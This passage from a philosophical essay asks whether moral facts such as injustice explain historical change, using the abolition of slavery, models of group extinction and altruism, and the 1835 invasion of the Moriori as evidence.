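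Railton's example of a roof suggests an answer. Weak rafters may hold for years until a heavy snowfall, and then both their weakness and the snow explain the collapse. Similarly, Cohen needs to claim only that injustice made slavery easier to bring down. But this makes his claim harder to test, because a defender can always say that an unjust institution which survives has not yet faced enough pressure. Sturgeon offers a more testable claim, that opposition arose where it did partly because slavery in North America was worse than elsewhere. That comparison is difficult, though, because slaves on the sugar plantations of Brazil and the Caribbean died at much higher rates than slaves in the United States.

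Scholars disagree about the underlying cause of these moral changes. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that the main cause was a change in the social and economic conditions in which people formed their moral judgements, and in what they could know. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasises honour. A review of his work in The New York Review of Books notes that people had long made moral arguments against slavery, duelling and footbinding without changing how anyone behaved. Rehren and Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Brisbane's change of mind is a vivid example, but the case of one slaveholder can't show that arguments persuaded many others.

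Blake also objects that injustice is more resilient than Cohen supposes, because people are good at persuading themselves that an institution that benefits them is just. He regards economic inequality in the United States as unjust, yet many of the Americans who lose from it vote to keep it. His other objection concerns what it means for an institution to disappear. The United States abolished slavery after the Civil War, but once federal troops had left the South, Jim Crow segregation brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant.

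### Does "injustice" add anything?

A sceptic can accept Cohen's history but leave out the second step. Slaves resisted because slavery hurt them, and their resistance made it costly. Calling slavery "unjust" does not seem to add anything to this explanation.

David Brink's example of South Africa under apartheid offers one reply. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, compares it to explaining a cracked glass by saying that the water in it was at 100°C. Particular molecules broke the glass, but if those molecules had moved differently at the same temperature, others would have broken it. Similarly, particular laws provoked protest in South Africa, but slightly different laws would have provoked it too if they were also unjust. Citing injustice therefore gives us information that a list of the laws does not.

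This shows that we need a general description, but it doesn't have to be a moral one. Brink wrote "racial oppression", and Sinclair substituted "injustice". A phrase such as "laws that systematically damaged the interests of most of the population" is also general enough. "Injustice" may be too general, since it also covers wrongs to people who cannot protest, and those wrongs cause no unrest.

A better reply is that "conflict of interests" leaves out people's moral judgments about whose claim is better. Abolition conflicted with interests too, and slaveholders fought a war to protect theirs. But many people with nothing to gain took the slaves' side. In the 1790s, for example, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain gave up sugar grown by slaves. They thought the slaves had the better claim, and we cannot describe that thought without moral terms.

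Harman could answer that their *belief* about the slaves' claim explains the boycott. A realist then has to show that they believed it because it was true. Brisbane's story isn't enough to show this. He seems to have changed his mind in response to a good argument, but the argument only showed him that his beliefs were inconsistent. He could have resolved the inconsistency by giving up his republican principles instead, and some defenders of slavery did reject the idea that all men are created equal.

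Railton can avoid this dispute by saying that the injustice *is* the failure to count everyone's interests equally. Asking what injustice adds to that failure would then be like asking what water adds to H₂O, and the sceptic would already be citing a moral fact in their own explanation. The drawback is that people can accept the explanation without caring about justice. A general in A could agree that oppressed peoples tend to rebel and conclude that A needs a larger garrison. Sinclair argues that moral realism does not follow even if moral explanations are sometimes good.

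The case of slavery is also weaker evidence for agent-neutral value than for realism. Slaves had reason to resist because slavery was bad for them, and someone who thinks all value is agent-relative can accept that. Only the people who joined them with nothing to gain acted as if the slaves' suffering gave everyone reason to oppose slavery.

### Groups that disappeared

Slavery ended while the people it had oppressed were still there, so to find out whether norms affect the survival of whole groups, we need records of groups that disappeared. The anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected such records in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), from reports on small societies in New Guinea. Depending on the region, 1.6 to 31.3 per cent of groups went extinct per generation. The survivors of a defeated group often scattered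 and joined other groups, so a group could go extinct, and its norms die out, even though many of its members lived.

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that a norm that benefits its group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that groups with the norm never go extinct, that a fraction *e* of the other groups do so in each generation, and that the surviving groups replace them in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) per generation. For the norm to spread from a tenth of all groups to nine tenths, this ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes

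ln(81) / −ln(1 − *e*) generations.

If *e* is 10 per cent, this is about 42 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. If *e* is 20 per cent, it is about 20 generations, or 500 years. A norm that only reduced the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 per cent per generation would need about 5,000 years.

Selection of this kind is far too slow to explain the end of slavery, which took about a century from the first large campaigns in Britain to abolition in Brazil in 1888. People must have changed their minds, copied their neighbours or given in to force. We can also learn little from a few centuries of history about which norms would become common if groups could spread them only by outlasting their rivals.

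*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles 2009) uses older samples, drawn from 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic studies of hunter-gatherers. On average, warfare caused about 14 per cent of deaths, but the share varied widely. It was 46 per cent at one ancient cemetery in Nubia and 3 per cent at another nearby from the same period. Among the Ache of Paraguay it was 30 per cent, and at Gobero in Niger it was zero.

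Bowles uses these figures to ask how costly it could be to help one's group and still have the trait spread. In his model, each group has a probability *k* of fighting another group in any generation. The winner doubles in size and the loser disappears. Let *a* be the amount by which the chance of winning rises as a group goes from having no altruists to consisting entirely of them, and let *F* be the share of genetic variation that lies between groups and not within them. In large groups, altruism can spread if its cost to the altruist is less than

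2*ka* × *F*/(1 − *F*).

Suppose a group fights in one generation out of four, altruism raises its chance of winning by half, and *F* is 0.1. Altruism can then spread if it reduces an altruist's reproductive success by less than about 2.8 per cent. If groups fought half as often, this limit would be half as high.

Bowles concludes that ancient warfare was deadly enough to favour altruism even when it put the individual at a considerable disadvantage. This supports the idea that a group's behaviour affects its survival, but the altruism includes a willingness to fight outsiders. His model also deals with genes, although he thinks it can be extended to culture. The skeletal evidence for ancient warfare is hard to interpret because early hunter-gatherers killed each other with the same weapons they used on animals. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki calls the role of warfare in human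 evolution one of the most contentious topics in the field.

### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had a documented norm against killing. According to their tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku had forbidden it. Men could settle a quarrel by fighting with staffs, but they had to stop as soon as one of them drew blood. This norm probably suited a small population on remote islands, where a feud could have ruined everyone.

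In November and December 1835, a ship carried about 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes to the islands in two voyages. They had guns and began to claim the land. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, held a council. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted that Nunuku's law was still binding, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers attacked before the offer was made. They killed more than 200 people and enslaved the rest, many of whom later died of disease and despair. By 1862 only about 100 Moriori were left.

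For the elders, Nunuku's law was a constraint in the strict sense, since they kept it even when breaking it might have saved more lives. Their belief in it almost certainly affected what happened. The council would have made the same decision if the elders had been mistaken about the law, so its truth seems to have made no difference, and Harman's explanation in terms of beliefs is enough in this case.

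Nobody can be sure that fighting would have saved the Moriori. They outnumbered the invaders, many of whom were weak from the voyage when they landed. But muskets had recently allowed some Māori tribes to defeat others that fought back hard. The invaders, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, had themselves lost their homes in those wars despite their warlike code.

One of the invaders later told New Zealand's Native Land Court that they had taken the islands in accordance with their custom. An agent relativist who accepted his account of that custom would have to agree that the invaders did nothing wrong. In 1870 the court awarded almost all the land to Ngāti Mutunga. The Moriori survived, and their descendants have revived their culture and still honour Nunuku's law.

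### How little the record can settle

The Moriori case is well known partly because survivors described it. In 1862 Moriori elders wrote down the names of everyone alive when the ship came. Groups with no survivors usually left no such list, so historians cannot tell how many peaceful societies were destroyed in the same way, or how many violent ones destroyed each other. Even the extinctions in New Guinea are known mostly from what the remaining groups told anthropologists.

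The cases that survive in the record are not independent. If many societies gave up slavery because each found that it did not work, that would be good evidence for Railton's mechanism. But Britain used its navy and its treaties to press other countries to end the slave trade, and reformers copied each other's arguments. The draft on moral convergence makes the general point that historical evidence counts for much less when societies have influenced one another. The historian Christopher Brown says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the way slavery became unacceptable suggests moral progress is far from inevitable.

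People who expect good values to win often point to the success of liberal democracies. Joe Carlsmith warns that a century or so of liberal success is a small sample. If a coin toss had decided each of the two world wars and the Cold War, the liberal side would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. These may not even count as three separate contests, because largely the same countries led the winning side each time. In both world wars they also had help from Russia, first under a tsar and then under Stalin.
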